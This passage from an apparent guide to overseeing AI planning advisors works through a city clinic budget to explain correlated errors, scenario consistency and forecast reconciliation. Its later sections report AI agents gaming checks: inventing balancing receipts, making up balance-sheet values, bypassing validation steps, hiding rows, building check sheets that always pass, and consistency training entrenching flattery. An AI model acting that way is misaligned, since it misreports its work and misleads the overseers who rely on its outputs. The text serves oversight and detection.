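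Models newer than GPT-4.1 can also be confidently wrong. In a smaller test with ten answers per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the science questions and was wrong on 36% of those. On the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, compared with about five expected by chance.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned before answering. The study used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing anything else about the model. Each version answered every question eight times, across five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on for both sizes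 on all five tests. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger.

But reasoning also made the models wrong less often. On average over the ten comparisons, the share of questions that the models answered correctly less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. A reasoning model is therefore a better advisor, but when it makes a mistake, running it again is less likely to reveal the mistake.

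Changing the question slightly doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of each question from financial exams and company accounts, for example reworded, translated, or with irrelevant facts added. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In more than three-quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

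The two models also shared many of these errors. Of the 4,264 test items that both models answered, they were both consistently wrong on 159, about 3.5 times as many as if their errors were independent. Hard questions may account for some of the excess.

An overseer who chooses an advisor because it agrees with itself may not get one with a firmer grasp of the subject. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models in medicine by having them produce something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model might write a question whose correct answer is "none of the above" and then try to answer it. Models that agreed with their own work more often also repeated more of the medical mistakes on a list that doctors had confirmed, even after adjusting for scores on a medical exam.

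With only ten models, this could reflect some other difference between them. Individual models did not make more mistakes on the topics where they were more consistent. The result is still a good reason not to choose an advisor because it agrees with itself, and not to count its approval of its own plan as a second opinion.

### What agreement is good for

These studies also give good evidence for comparing answers. In Zhang and colleagues' data, answers with a consistency score below 0.8 were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 6% of the time for the rest. Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the overall error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but when any dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

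Althoubi tested how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the Qwen3 models, the right answer had more agreement about 81–96% of the time. For Gemma 3 12B, the figure was only about 60% on a graduate-level science test, where Althoubi estimated that about half of the model's right answers were lucky guesses. None of the methods that weighted votes by the model's confidence reliably beat a simple majority vote.

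Whether a result like this is good enough depends on how the overseer uses it. If the finance director has time to investigate five figures in the plan, she should start with those whose estimates disagree, because they are much more likely to be wrong. But she shouldn't approve the others just because their estimates match. Most of the wrong answers in Zhang and colleagues' test were in the consistent group, which was far larger.

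Overseers can also use agreement to decide when to stop asking. Ding calculated that stopping once the answers had settled would have used 60% fewer answers without increasing errors. If five sessions give almost the same running cost, the finance director can spend the rest of her time consulting a source other than the advisor.

### Making the second estimate independent

According to a passage that Broomell and Budescu quote, experts' opinions overlap because experts use the same information, use similar methods, and hear each other's views. An overseer can address all three causes.

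The first priority is usually to find different data. If the advisor took the wage from an old pay scale in the briefing documents, a second model with the same documents will probably do the same. The finance director should instead give the second estimator the city's payroll, or ask a neighbouring city what it pays. Two documents that copied the old pay scale count as one source. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model of expert judgement, correlation between the pieces of information that experts rely on is central to how much their opinions overlap.

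A less precise source can still be worth using if it adds new information. Suppose the advisor's error has a variance of 1. Averaging its estimate with one from a similar model, whose error also has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the advisor's, reduces the variance only to 0.9. Averaging it instead with a rougher estimate from payroll records, whose error has a variance of 1.5 but is uncorrelated with the advisor's, reduces the variance to 0.625. Low correlation isn't enough by itself, because the errors of someone guessing at random are also uncorrelated with everyone else's.

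Using different methods helps too. GAO's *The Four Characteristics of a Reliable Cost Estimate and their Best Practices* recommends estimating the major costs by a second method, as well as getting an independent estimate. For building costs, the finance director could compare an estimate based on labour and materials with the final bills for past clinics. But having the same person use a second method may add less than bringing in a second person. In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, researchers averaged people's estimates of how strongly quantities were correlated, and accuracy generally improved much more when they added experts than when they added methods.

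The second estimator also shouldn't see the first answer. The finance director can remove the plan's costs from the documents but leave the number of clinics, the opening dates and the services, so that both estimates are for the same project. She should write the request herself, since a summary by the advisor could pass on the advisor's assumptions. The second estimator should then record a figure, a range and the sources used before anyone reveals the plan's number. A model that reads the plan first can still be useful as a critic, but its estimate is no longer independent.

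For the clinic plan, she could get the wage from the payroll office, construction costs from builders' final bills, and visit numbers from attendance records, then have a second model estimate the rest. When the first two clinics open, she can compare each source's figures with what the city paid and see which sources tend to make the same mistakes before she relies on their agreement about the next four.

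## Reconciling the plan across scenarios

By the time the first two clinics open, the city may also learn that its funder is cutting the grant from 12 a year to 9, so the finance director asks the advisor for a second budget for that case. Each budget now describes a *scenario*, which is a possible future together with what the city will do in it and what will result.

The oil company Shell made this way of planning well known in the early 1970s. According to Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, Shell's planners had described a future in which producer countries restricted the oil supply, so its leaders had already thought through such a disruption when the 1973 embargo came.

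Scenarios are supposed to differ, but they all start from the same city on the same day, so an overseer can still check several things across them.

| What must agree | Clinic plan |
|---|---|
| Starting data | Both budgets begin with 10 in cash and use the same wage |
| Identities within each scenario | Opening cash + grant − spending = closing cash, every year |
| Outputs and their inputs | Fewer clinics mean fewer staff and fewer visits |
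| Decisions made before the scenarios diverge | Year 1 spending is the same in both |
| The headline figure | Expected visits equal the average over the scenarios, weighted by probability |

### A cut in the grant

If the funder cuts the grant after year 1 and the city changes nothing, the city ends year 3 short by 5. If the city instead delays the last two clinics, it saves 5 on building and 4 on pay, and ends year 3 with 4 left over.

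| | Full grant | Cut, same spending | Cut, two clinics delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 closing cash | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Grant in years 2 and 3 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Year 2 spending | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Year 2 closing cash | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Year 3 spending | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| Year 3 closing cash | 1 | −5 | 4 |
| Clinics in year 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Visits in year 3 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |

Suppose the advisor chooses the delay but makes two mistakes in the low-grant budget. The budget still lists 60,000 visits in year 3 and gives year 1 spending as 8 instead of 11.

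The finance director can catch the first mistake without looking at the other budget, because four clinics can handle only 40,000 visits. The second is harder to see. If the low-grant budget gives only yearly totals, year 1 closes at 10 + 12 − 8 = 14, year 2 at 14 + 9 − 15 = 8, and year 3 at 8 + 9 − 10 = 7. The arithmetic is correct in every line, but the city appears 3 better off than it would be.

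An overseer can find both mistakes by subtracting one budget from the other. Each difference should have a cause, and every figure that depends on the grant or the number of clinics should differ. These budgets show the same number of visits despite two fewer clinics, and different spending in year 1, when the scenarios have not yet diverged.

### Decisions made before the facts are known

The mistake in year 1 spending breaks a rule called *non-anticipativity*, which says that a decision can't depend on information that isn't available yet. The rule comes from stochastic programming, a branch of mathematics for making decisions in stages while the future is uncertain. At the first stage nobody has observed anything that separates the scenarios, so the first decision must be the same in all of them, as *Randomized Progressive Hedging methods for Multi-stage Stochastic Programming* (2020)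 explains.

Later decisions follow the same logic. Let *ξ*(*t*, *s*) be what happens at time *t* in scenario *s*, and let *x*(*t*, *s*) be the decision taken then. In the form given by *Multi-stage Stochastic Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow with Storage* (2021), the rule for any two scenarios *s* and *s*′ is

if *ξ*(*τ*, *s*) = *ξ*(*τ*, *s*′) for every *τ* ≤ *t*, then *x*(*t*, *s*) = *x*(*t*, *s*′).

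Suppose the advisor adds a third scenario, in which the funder cuts the grant after year 2. Until then, the city can't tell this scenario from the one with no cut, so the two budgets must have the same spending in years 1 and 2. The city can save money only in year 3. If it has already signed the building contracts by then, it can avoid only the 4 in pay for the new staff, and it ends with 8 + 9 − 15 = 2.

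To apply the rule, the overseer needs to know when the city learns the fact relevant to each decision and when it commits itself. If the builder insists on a contract for all six clinics in year 1, the city can't save the building money after an early cut. Delaying only the hiring would leave the city at −1, so the low-grant budget would fail even with year 1 spending corrected to 11.

A difference between early decisions can also be a false alarm. The funder may have warned the city before the city spent the year 1 money. Or the city may want to spend only 8 in year 1 as a precaution. That is allowed, but the full-grant budget must then also show 8, along with whatever the city gave up to save the other 3.

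The advisor can avoid the problem by writing the plan as a tree, with a single budget for year 1 that branches when the funder decides. *A Node Formulation for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2021) points out that a model with one set of decisions at each branching point satisfies non-anticipativity automatically. A model with a separate sheet for each scenario needs extra equations to enforce it and is generally much larger. An overseer who receives separate sheets has to check those equations herself.

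### The headline figure

A council member may read only the summary, which might include the line "60,000 visits a year by year 3". That figure assumes the full grant. If there is a 0.3 chance of a cut that lowers visits to 40,000, the expected number is 0.7 × 60,000 + 0.3 × 40,000 = 54,000. The summary can use either number if the number is labeled as the full-grant figure or the expected figure.

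The advisor has to calculate closing cash for each scenario first and then average the results, which gives an expected closing cash of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9. If it instead averaged the grants, getting 11.1 for years 2 and 3, and ran the original six-clinic budget once, closing cash would be −0.8, because a single run leaves out the city's option to delay two clinics after a cut.

An average can also hide a shortfall. If the chance of a cut were 0.1 and the city had no fallback, expected closing cash would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. But if the cut happened, the city would be short by 5 and couldn't use the surplus from the other scenario to pay its staff. The overseer should check that cash stays above zero in every scenario, not just on average.

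The probabilities have to satisfy the rules for related forecasts, and they may also depend on the plan. For example, a funder might be more likely to cut a city's grant if the first clinics open late. If the city saves money in year 1 by opening them late, the advisor can't keep using 0.3.

### Making regional forecasts add up

Within each scenario, forecasts for parts of the city must add up to the forecast for the whole, and monthly forecasts must add up to yearly ones. Forecasters call a set of forecasts *coherent* when it adds up this way, which seldom happens when each forecast is made separately.

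Suppose that for year 3 of the full-grant scenario, the advisor forecasts 28,000 visits in the north and 26,000 in the south, but 60,000 for the city. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation* (2025) describes the standard remedies. A *bottom-up* method keeps the district forecasts and changes the total to 54,000. A *top-down* method keeps the total of 60,000 and divides it between the districts. Both methods ignore some of the forecasts, so later methods use all of them.

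*Forecast reconciliation* of this kind applies the least-squares adjustment from the section on budget identities to forecasts. Let *ŷ* be the list of original forecasts, *b* the unknown district figures, and *S* the matrix that turns district figures into the full list by adding them up. The method chooses *b* to minimise

(*ŷ* − *Sb*)ᵀ*W*⁻¹(*ŷ* − *Sb*),

where *W* again holds the error variances and covariances. The solution is *b* = (*S*ᵀ*W*⁻¹*S*)⁻¹*S*ᵀ*W*⁻¹*ŷ*, and the reconciled forecasts are *Sb*. If the three forecasts are equally reliable and their errors are independent, each moves by a third of the gap of 6,000, giving 30,000 in the north, 28,000 in the south and 58,000 in total.

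Some quantities, such as the number of nurses or clinics, have to be whole numbers. In an example from *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025), the forecasts for two parts are 1.5 and 5.6, and the forecast for their total is 8.7. A weighted least-squares method changes them to about 1.7, 6.1 and 7.8, while a method restricted to whole numbers gives 2, 6 and 8.

The most widely used version, minimum-trace reconciliation, picks the adjustment with the smallest total error variance but assumes the original forecasts are right on average, according to *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026). So, like the adjustment of budget figures, it can't correct an error that all the forecasts share.

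Reconciliation can also spread a mistake over correct figures, as it did with the treasurer's mistyped total. The faulty low-grant budget lists four clinics with 10,000 visits each but a total of 60,000. Least squares with equal weights would raise each clinic to 14,000 and lower the total to 56,000. The figures would then add up, but every clinic would be 4,000 visits over its capacity.

### Checking whether circumstances fit together

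Assumptions can contradict each other without violating any equation. A best-case scenario might combine a full grant, clinics that open on time, and easy hiring. But opening six clinics uses up the local supply of nurses, so hiring may not stay easy.

*Cross-impact balance analysis*, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, tests such combinations. The analyst lists the main factors and a few possible states for each. Experts then score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The scores for the clinics might look like this, with each row giving the influence of one state on the others.

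| | Grant: full | Grant: cut | Hiring: easy | Hiring: hard | Opening: on time | Opening: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full grant** | – | – | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| **Grant cut** | – | – | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| **Easy hiring** | 0 | 0 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| **Hard hiring** | 0 | 0 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| **On time** | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | – | – |
| **Late** | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | – | – |

To test a scenario, the analyst takes the rows for its states and adds up each column. A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the chosen state has the highest total or ties for it. In symbols, let *z* be the scenario, *zᵢ* the state it gives to factor *i*, and *Cᵢⱼ*(*k*, *l*) the influence of state *k* of factor *i* on state *l* of factor *j*. The scenario is consistent if

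Σᵢ *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) ≥ Σᵢ *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*) for every factor *j* and every state *l* of that factor.

In the best case, the full grant scores +1 against −1 for a cut, and opening on time scores +3 against −3 for opening late. But easy hiring scores −1 against +1 for hard hiring, so the scenario is inconsistent. Changing hiring to "hard" makes it consistent. The only other consistent combination of the eight is a grant cut, late openings and easy hiring.

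Larger cases are harder to repair. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, gives an example of five people who influence each other's opinions. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, and only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. One inconsistent combination takes five rounds of changes to become consistent, because correcting one person's opinion keeps making another's inconsistent.

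### What the method found in climate scenarios

The best-known test of the method used the emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published in 2000 and presented as equally plausible. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) scored the scenarios' assumptions and found that the four main storylines varied widely in consistency. They also found that the set had too few futures with very carbon-intensive development.

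Of these two findings, the missing futures are the firmer result because they depend less on the scores. In Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, some highly carbon-intensive futures were fully consistent and stayed so when the judgments changed. The scenarios with the lowest emissions, by contrast, became much more consistent when Schweizer assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence.

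*Socio-technical energy scenarios*, a review by Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), reports that a few other comparisons also found futures that expert groups had missed when they relied on intuition. Weimer-Jehle invented the method, but the review describes its weaknesses. An analysis typically covers only 10 to 20 factors. Because it scores them in pairs, it has trouble with a third factor that changes how two others interact. An expert group's agreed score may reflect a majority vote or the influence of powerful members. The review quotes the researcher Eric Kemp-Benedict, who warns that the worldviews of the people who fill in the table affect the result, and that the formal method can hide their influence.

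The clinic table is just as sensitive. If a new nursing college could supply enough staff for all six clinics, the influence of opening on hiring would be 0. Easy and hard hiring would then tie, and the best case would pass. The overseer should ask the advisor to justify each score, then change the doubtful ones to see which scenarios still pass.

She also shouldn't treat an inconsistent scenario as impossible. The original scores exclude the combination that would hurt the city most, a grant cut with late openings and hard hiring, because late openings leave more nurses available. But a new hospital in the next town could hire those nurses. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) similarly argues that cross-impact methods without probabilities are a problem in risk assessment, because the aim there is usually to avoid underestimating the risk. Song, Zhang and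 Lu (2025) note in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition* that a consistent scenario may still be unlikely.

### Scenarios written by AI

There is little direct evidence on how well AI advisors keep several scenarios of one plan consistent, and recent studies of AI-written scenarios have mostly tested other things. In *AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025), two of the researchers judged 30 of 34 generated scenarios valid, meaning they depicted the impacts the prompt asked for. Evaluators then scored the valid scenarios on whether they were grounded in the source material, answered the prompt and used relevant context. A set of scenarios could do well on all three measures and still start from different populations or budgets.

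In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used AI to supply the judgments for a cross-impact analysis. Gemini 3 Flash Preview played five experts on Germany's energy transition, who debated each score and then agreed on one. The analysis covered 15 factors with three states each, which allows more than 14 million combinations. A program then ran 10,000 simulations, changing the scores at random to see how the results varied.

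Ross and Ross kept the full discussions so that others could trace each score, but the transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so an overseer could read only a sample. The same model played all five experts. Randomly changing the scores tests whether small errors in them matter, but it is unlikely to correct a belief that the model holds in all five roles. Ross and Ross caution that consistent scores are necessary but not sufficient for a coherent story.

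An overseer can gather her own evidence by asking the advisor for budgets at several grant levels and subtracting them in pairs. She should supply the starting data herself, especially if the advisor writes each budget in a new chat. Models give contradictory answers more often across separate chats than within one, so the budgets could otherwise assume different wages.

### The future that nobody wrote down

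A set of scenarios can pass all of these checks and still leave out what actually happens. To reduce this risk, Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program, also called Polyscene, that searches for every outcome a chain of permitted events can reach, using a conventional planning program instead of a language model. Starting from the state of six countries in January 2021 and allowing up to five events, it found that five of the 15 pairs of countries could go to war, including all three pairs that did over the next five years. But the researchers built the model after those wars had started, so hindsight may have helped them choose which events to permit.

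The same program produced scenarios for a manufacturer that receives parts through the Suez Canal. They included the blockage of the canal in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea starting in December 2023, but not the production stops of January 2024, which a manufacturer would most want to know about. A search can cover every combination of the events in its model, but only those events that someone thought to include.

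Overseers can find missing scenarios by starting from failure and working backwards. With the last two clinics delayed, the city enters year 2 with 11 in cash, receives two grants of *g*, and spends 15 and then 10. It stays solvent if 11 + 2*g* − 25 ≥ 0, so the grant must be at least 7. The finance director can then ask the funder whether the grant could fall below 7, without having to guess the size of a cut.

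She should repeat the calculation with other assumptions changed at the same time. If the wage is 0.12, the city enters year 2 with 10.2 and spends 16.6 in year 2 and 11.6 in year 3, so the lowest safe grant rises to 9. A cut to 9 would then leave the city with nothing at the end of year 3, compared with 4 in the advisor's low-grant budget.

The low-grant budget also stops before the delayed clinics open. If the city opens them in year 4 and the grant stays at 9, spending returns to 19 and the year ends at 4 + 9 − 19 = −6. Before accepting "delay" as the fallback, the finance director should ask when the last two clinics will open and who will pay for them.

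## Plans built to pass their own checks

When the clinic plan fails a check, the finance director usually sends it back and the advisor revises it. After a few rounds, the plan passes every check. But if the advisor would have kept revising until the plan passed, passing is weak evidence that the plan is sound.

Suppose again that the finance director is 60% confident in a first draft, that sound plans always pass, and that a quarter of faulty plans pass too. Out of 100 such drafts, 60 are sound, 10 are faulty but pass, and 30 fail. A draft that passes the first time therefore has a 60 in 70 chance of being sound, or about 86%.

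Suppose the advisor then revises the 30 failed drafts until they pass. If it finds and corrects the real mistakes every time, 90 of the 100 final plans are sound. If it only adjusts numbers until the check stops failing, 60 are sound, and she learns nothing from a plan's passing. A pass after revision is as reassuring as a pass on the first try only if about 86% of the repairs correct the real mistake. She should also ask for the first draft, with a list of what failed and how the advisor fixed it.

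Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### A plug in the clinic plan

Suppose the advisor uses the true wage of 0.12. The city then ends year 3 with a balance of −3.8, which the finance director would reject, so the advisor adds a line called "other receipts" with a made-up 4.8 to cover the shortfall.

| Year 3 | Without the plug | With the plug |
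|---|---|---|
| Opening cash | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Grant | 12 | 12 |
| Other receipts | – | 4.8 |
| Total spending | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Closing cash | −3.8 | 1 |

Every cost is now correct, and the budget adds up. The identities hold just as well for invented income as for real income. The advisor could make the plug even harder to notice by entering 1.6 in each of the three years, which would look like ordinary fees. Closing cash would then be 11.8, 8.8 and 1.

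The finance director can test a suspicious line by changing a figure that shouldn't affect it. Suppose she asks for a version with a wage of 0.13, which raises pay over the three years by 2.4. If "other receipts" also rises by 2.4, from 4.8 to 7.2, the advisor is calculating it from the shortfall, unless a contract ties the receipts to wages. If the line stays at 4.8, it could still be a plug that the advisor worked out once and typed in.

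An advisor can also use a balancing item honestly. If the advisor calls the same 4.8 "funding still to find", the council can see that the plan has a gap. If the city has a signed agreement to borrow up to 5, the advisor can enter a loan of 4.8, as long as the plan also shows the interest and repayments.

### Plugs without intent to deceive

A plug, a number adjusted so that the budget passes its check, may be a deliberate attempt to hide a shortfall. But the advisor may also have been optimising only for a balanced budget.

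The overseer can cause the problem herself if she asks for several drafts and keeps one that passes. Nobody has to adjust a number, because she may be selecting a draft for its mistakes. Suppose the true closing cash is −3.8, and each draft gets it wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4. About 17% of drafts will show a positive balance by luck. If she asks for ten drafts with independent errors, the chance that at least one shows a positive balance is about 85%.

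The advisor's intent does affect what she can believe afterwards. An advisor that hides a shortfall may also lie about where the money comes from, so its explanation isn't enough. A letter from whoever is supposed to pay the 4.8 would settle the question in every case, and she can ask for one without deciding whether the advisor meant to deceive her.

### Balance sheets with made-up values

There is evidence that AI agents do this in practice. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) collected 25 financial modelling tasks of the kind investment banks give their analysts, such as valuing a company or forecasting its accounts. The agents had to find the source documents and build a working spreadsheet from scratch. Human experts also built spreadsheets for ten of the tasks, and finance experts graded all the results using detailed scoring guides.

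| | Average score | Average hours per task | Spreadsheets easier to rebuild than repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 18.3 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 0.97 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 0.71 | 6 of 10 |

The gap in scores was modest, and GPT-5.4 beat the human on three of the ten tasks. But the agents' spreadsheets had faults that a reader could easily miss. In a balance sheet, assets must equal liabilities plus the owners' equity. The agents often met this requirement by making up implausible values. In several cases they included validation steps that they then bypassed or that had no effect as built.

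The agents also often typed in numbers where the spreadsheet needed formulas. A typed total can match its parts when the agent delivers the file, but it won't update when someone corrects one of them. In one case, an agent built about 88 hidden rows in white text instead of using the spreadsheet program's built-in tool for the job. Krumdick and colleagues describe this as concealing the workaround, although the file alone can't show whether the agent hid the rows to mislead anyone or just to keep the page tidy.

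These findings come from reviews of 20 AI-built spreadsheets, so they don't show how common plugs are in other work. The human experts' forecasts weren't always good either. Their spreadsheets were mechanically sound, but some assumed that a cost would stay at a fixed percentage of sales even when past figures showed a trend, and a spreadsheet can balance despite a weak assumption like that.

Even with the detailed scoring guides, an AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also gave the agents' work higher scores than the experts did. But the guides raised the correlation between its scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62.

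### Check sheets that cannot fail

Newer models make fewer mechanical mistakes, but their checks have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks. The hardest would take an experienced modeller about 33 hours. The paper reports tests of more than 20 combinations of AI model and software product, with models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

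To pass a task, an agent had to answer every numerical question correctly and break only a few of the more than 100 quality rules that applied. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Many of the rules concern layout and documentation, so the pass rate understates how accurate the agents' answers were. On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, the most accurate agent got every answer right 59% of the time.

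Most of the wrong answers came from mistakes that a consistency check would probably miss. Agents had misread the instructions in 44% of cases and lacked professional judgement in 28%. Some agents, for example, paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Like the wrong wage in the clinic plan, this kind of mistake can affect every total while the figures still agree with one another.

The agents had instructions to include a sheet of checks, with one overall flag that turns red if any check fails, and to compare the main results with outside benchmarks. Nearly all supplied a check sheet, but many of the checks could not have alerted anyone to a problem.

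| What the agent built | Why it gives no warning | Clinic version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years | An average always lies between the lowest and highest values | Set visits to the average at existing clinics, then check them against the range at the same clinics |
| Grok 4.6's overall flag showed "OK" unless a check showed the word "FAIL" | A broken check shows an error code instead of "FAIL" | The wage check breaks, and the cover still shows "OK" |
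| Claude Opus 5's overall flag, in its Excel version, was often plain text or permanently green | Its colour doesn't depend on the checks | Closing cash falls to −3.8 under a green flag |

In one of Opus 5's workbooks, the summary showed "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt schedule contained broken formulas. The fault in Grok's flag appeared in dozens of workbooks by several agents. An easy fix is to have the flag count the checks that passed and show "OK" only if that count equals the total number of checks.

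Poeltl and colleagues also found agents that did better. In Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Fable 5.1 often compared its main results with explicit outside ranges and recorded who had set each range and when. In a cash-flow task, for example, it checked debt payments, interest and cash this way. Some of its ranges still came from the spreadsheet's own inputs. Opus 5 also used outside ranges in Claude Cowork, but both models rarely did so in Excel, so an overseer can't assume a model will behave the same way in every product.

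GPT-6 Astra had the opposite strengths. Its overall flag turned red when a check failed, but its checks compared results only with other figures in the same workbook. Its output often included a statement that it had no external benchmark, so an overseer would at least know to supply one.

### Training an advisor to be consistent

A developer can also train the advisor itself to pass consistency checks. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should do this. Training usually scores each answer separately, so it can't easily detect a model that agrees with whatever each user believes, since every answer may look reasonable by itself. They propose scoring groups of related answers as well. In one version, training maximises

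usual training score + *λ* × consistency score,

where *λ* sets how much consistency counts. One attraction is that a developer can often tell whether two answers agree without knowing which is right. But Pres and colleagues accept that a model could score well by giving answers so cautious that they never conflict, so they advise against training on consistency alone.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, makes the idea more precise for probabilities, using a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability if and only if no combination of bets against it guarantees a profit. Like the measure that Paleka and colleagues used, the penalty is a guaranteed profit, in this case the largest one per unit staked:

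L(*p*) = max over *b* of min over *ω* of Σᵢ *bᵢ*(1ᵢ(*ω*) − *pᵢ*), with Σᵢ |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1.

Here *pᵢ* is the advisor's probability for event *i*, *bᵢ* is the stake on that event (negative for a bet against it), and 1ᵢ(*ω*) is 1 if the event happens in outcome *ω* and 0 otherwise. The earlier forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for two opposite events have a penalty of 0.05, the profit from staking 0.5 against each.

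The "if and only if" matters because a model trained on a few rules may learn to satisfy those and still break others. A penalty of zero means the probabilities the model gave contain no contradiction of any kind. But Andrews warns that a perfectly coherent model can have terrible beliefs, and recommends using the penalty only alongside other tests and training methods.

Both papers therefore accept that consistency isn't enough. The remaining dispute is whether training for consistency makes a consistency check less useful to the overseer. Suppose the advisor, before training, gives the wrong wage of 0.10 in seven sessions out of ten and the right wage of 0.12 in the other three. Two sessions will disagree 42% of the time, which would alert the finance director. If a developer then trains the advisor only to agree with itself, the easiest solution is to give the more common answer, 0.10,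 every time. The sessions would then never disagree, so comparing them would no longer alert the director that the wage is wrong.

If 0.12 had been the more common answer, the same training would have removed the error. The training can therefore make an advisor more accurate on questions it usually gets right and less accurate on the others. In both cases, the overseer can no longer detect a problem by asking the question twice.

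*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this worry. It tested models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits. Consistency training suppressed some erratic failures, such as exploiting flaws in a scoring system, but strengthened more coherent ones, especially flattery. The study relied partly on AI judges, and models with artificial faults may not behave like ordinary ones. It recommends correcting flattery before consistency training and testing the model for bad behaviour again afterwards.

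This seems to contradict the case for consistency training, since Pres and colleagues treat flattery as a kind of inconsistency that it could fix. Whether training reduces flattery probably depends on which questions the developer pairs. If the user expresses a different opinion in each question, a flattering model gives different answers, and training discourages the flattery. But training may reinforce it if both questions express the same opinion in different words, because the flattering answer stays the same.

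Developers can also make a model more consistent without aiming for it. Andrews cites an experiment in which a model's forecasts contradicted each other less after researchers trained it on the real outcomes of events it had forecast. An overseer would prefer this kind of training, because the consistency comes from learning about the world. The correlations between consistency and accuracy that Paleka and colleagues measured in models from 2024 may not hold for an advisor trained on the checks themselves. The overseer should compare such an advisor's forecasts with known outcomes again before relying on its consistency.

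### Checks the advisor cannot prepare for

The finance director should give the advisor the basic identities in advance, because it can use them to find honest mistakes. She should write other checks herself and withhold some until the plan is final, as she does with her related questions. She might then test whether cash stays above zero in every month, or whether the city can pay its staff in year 4. If the plan fails and is revised, she needs a new check. Fully verifying randomly chosen components works on the same principle.

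If the advisor supplies its own checks, the overseer can ask it for a figure that would make each one fail. No figure would fail a check that an average lies between the lowest and highest values, so she can delete that check.

Some checks should compare the plan's values with ranges from outside the plan. The overseer should choose each range before she sees the plan and record its source. The range also has to be narrow enough to catch a plausible mistake. For the wage, a range of 0.05 to 0.50 includes both 0.10 and 0.12, but a range of 0.115 to 0.125, based on the city's payroll, excludes 0.10.

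Every balancing item needs a source. For "other receipts", the finance director should ask who will pay, when, and under what agreement, and then confirm the answers with the payer. She should ask the same about lines labelled "adjustment", "miscellaneous", or something similar, however small, since several small balancing items can cover a large gap. If nobody has agreed to pay, the advisor should relabel the line as funding still to be found.

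### Planting errors to test the checks

The overseer can test whether her checks can fail by planting known errors in a copy of a sound plan. Suppose she starts with a version of the clinic plan that has a wage of 0.12, a grant of 14 and 7,000 visits per clinic. It ends year 3 with 2.2 in cash. She plants one error at a time and recalculates all the totals in every case except the first.

| Planted error | Totals add up | Cash stays above zero | Wage matches payroll | Every receipt has a document |
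|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 pay lowered by 2, totals unchanged | **Fails** | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Wage of 0.10 in every year | Passes | Passes | **Fails** | Passes |
| Extra rent of 3 in year 3 | Passes | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| Invented receipts of 3 in year 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes | **Fails** |
| 10,000 visits per clinic | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Each check catches one error that the others miss, so all four are worth keeping. None catches the wrong number of visits, so she needs another check, such as a comparison with attendance at existing clinics. She should also break one of the checks on purpose, for example by typing a word where a number belongs, to make sure the overall flag turns red.

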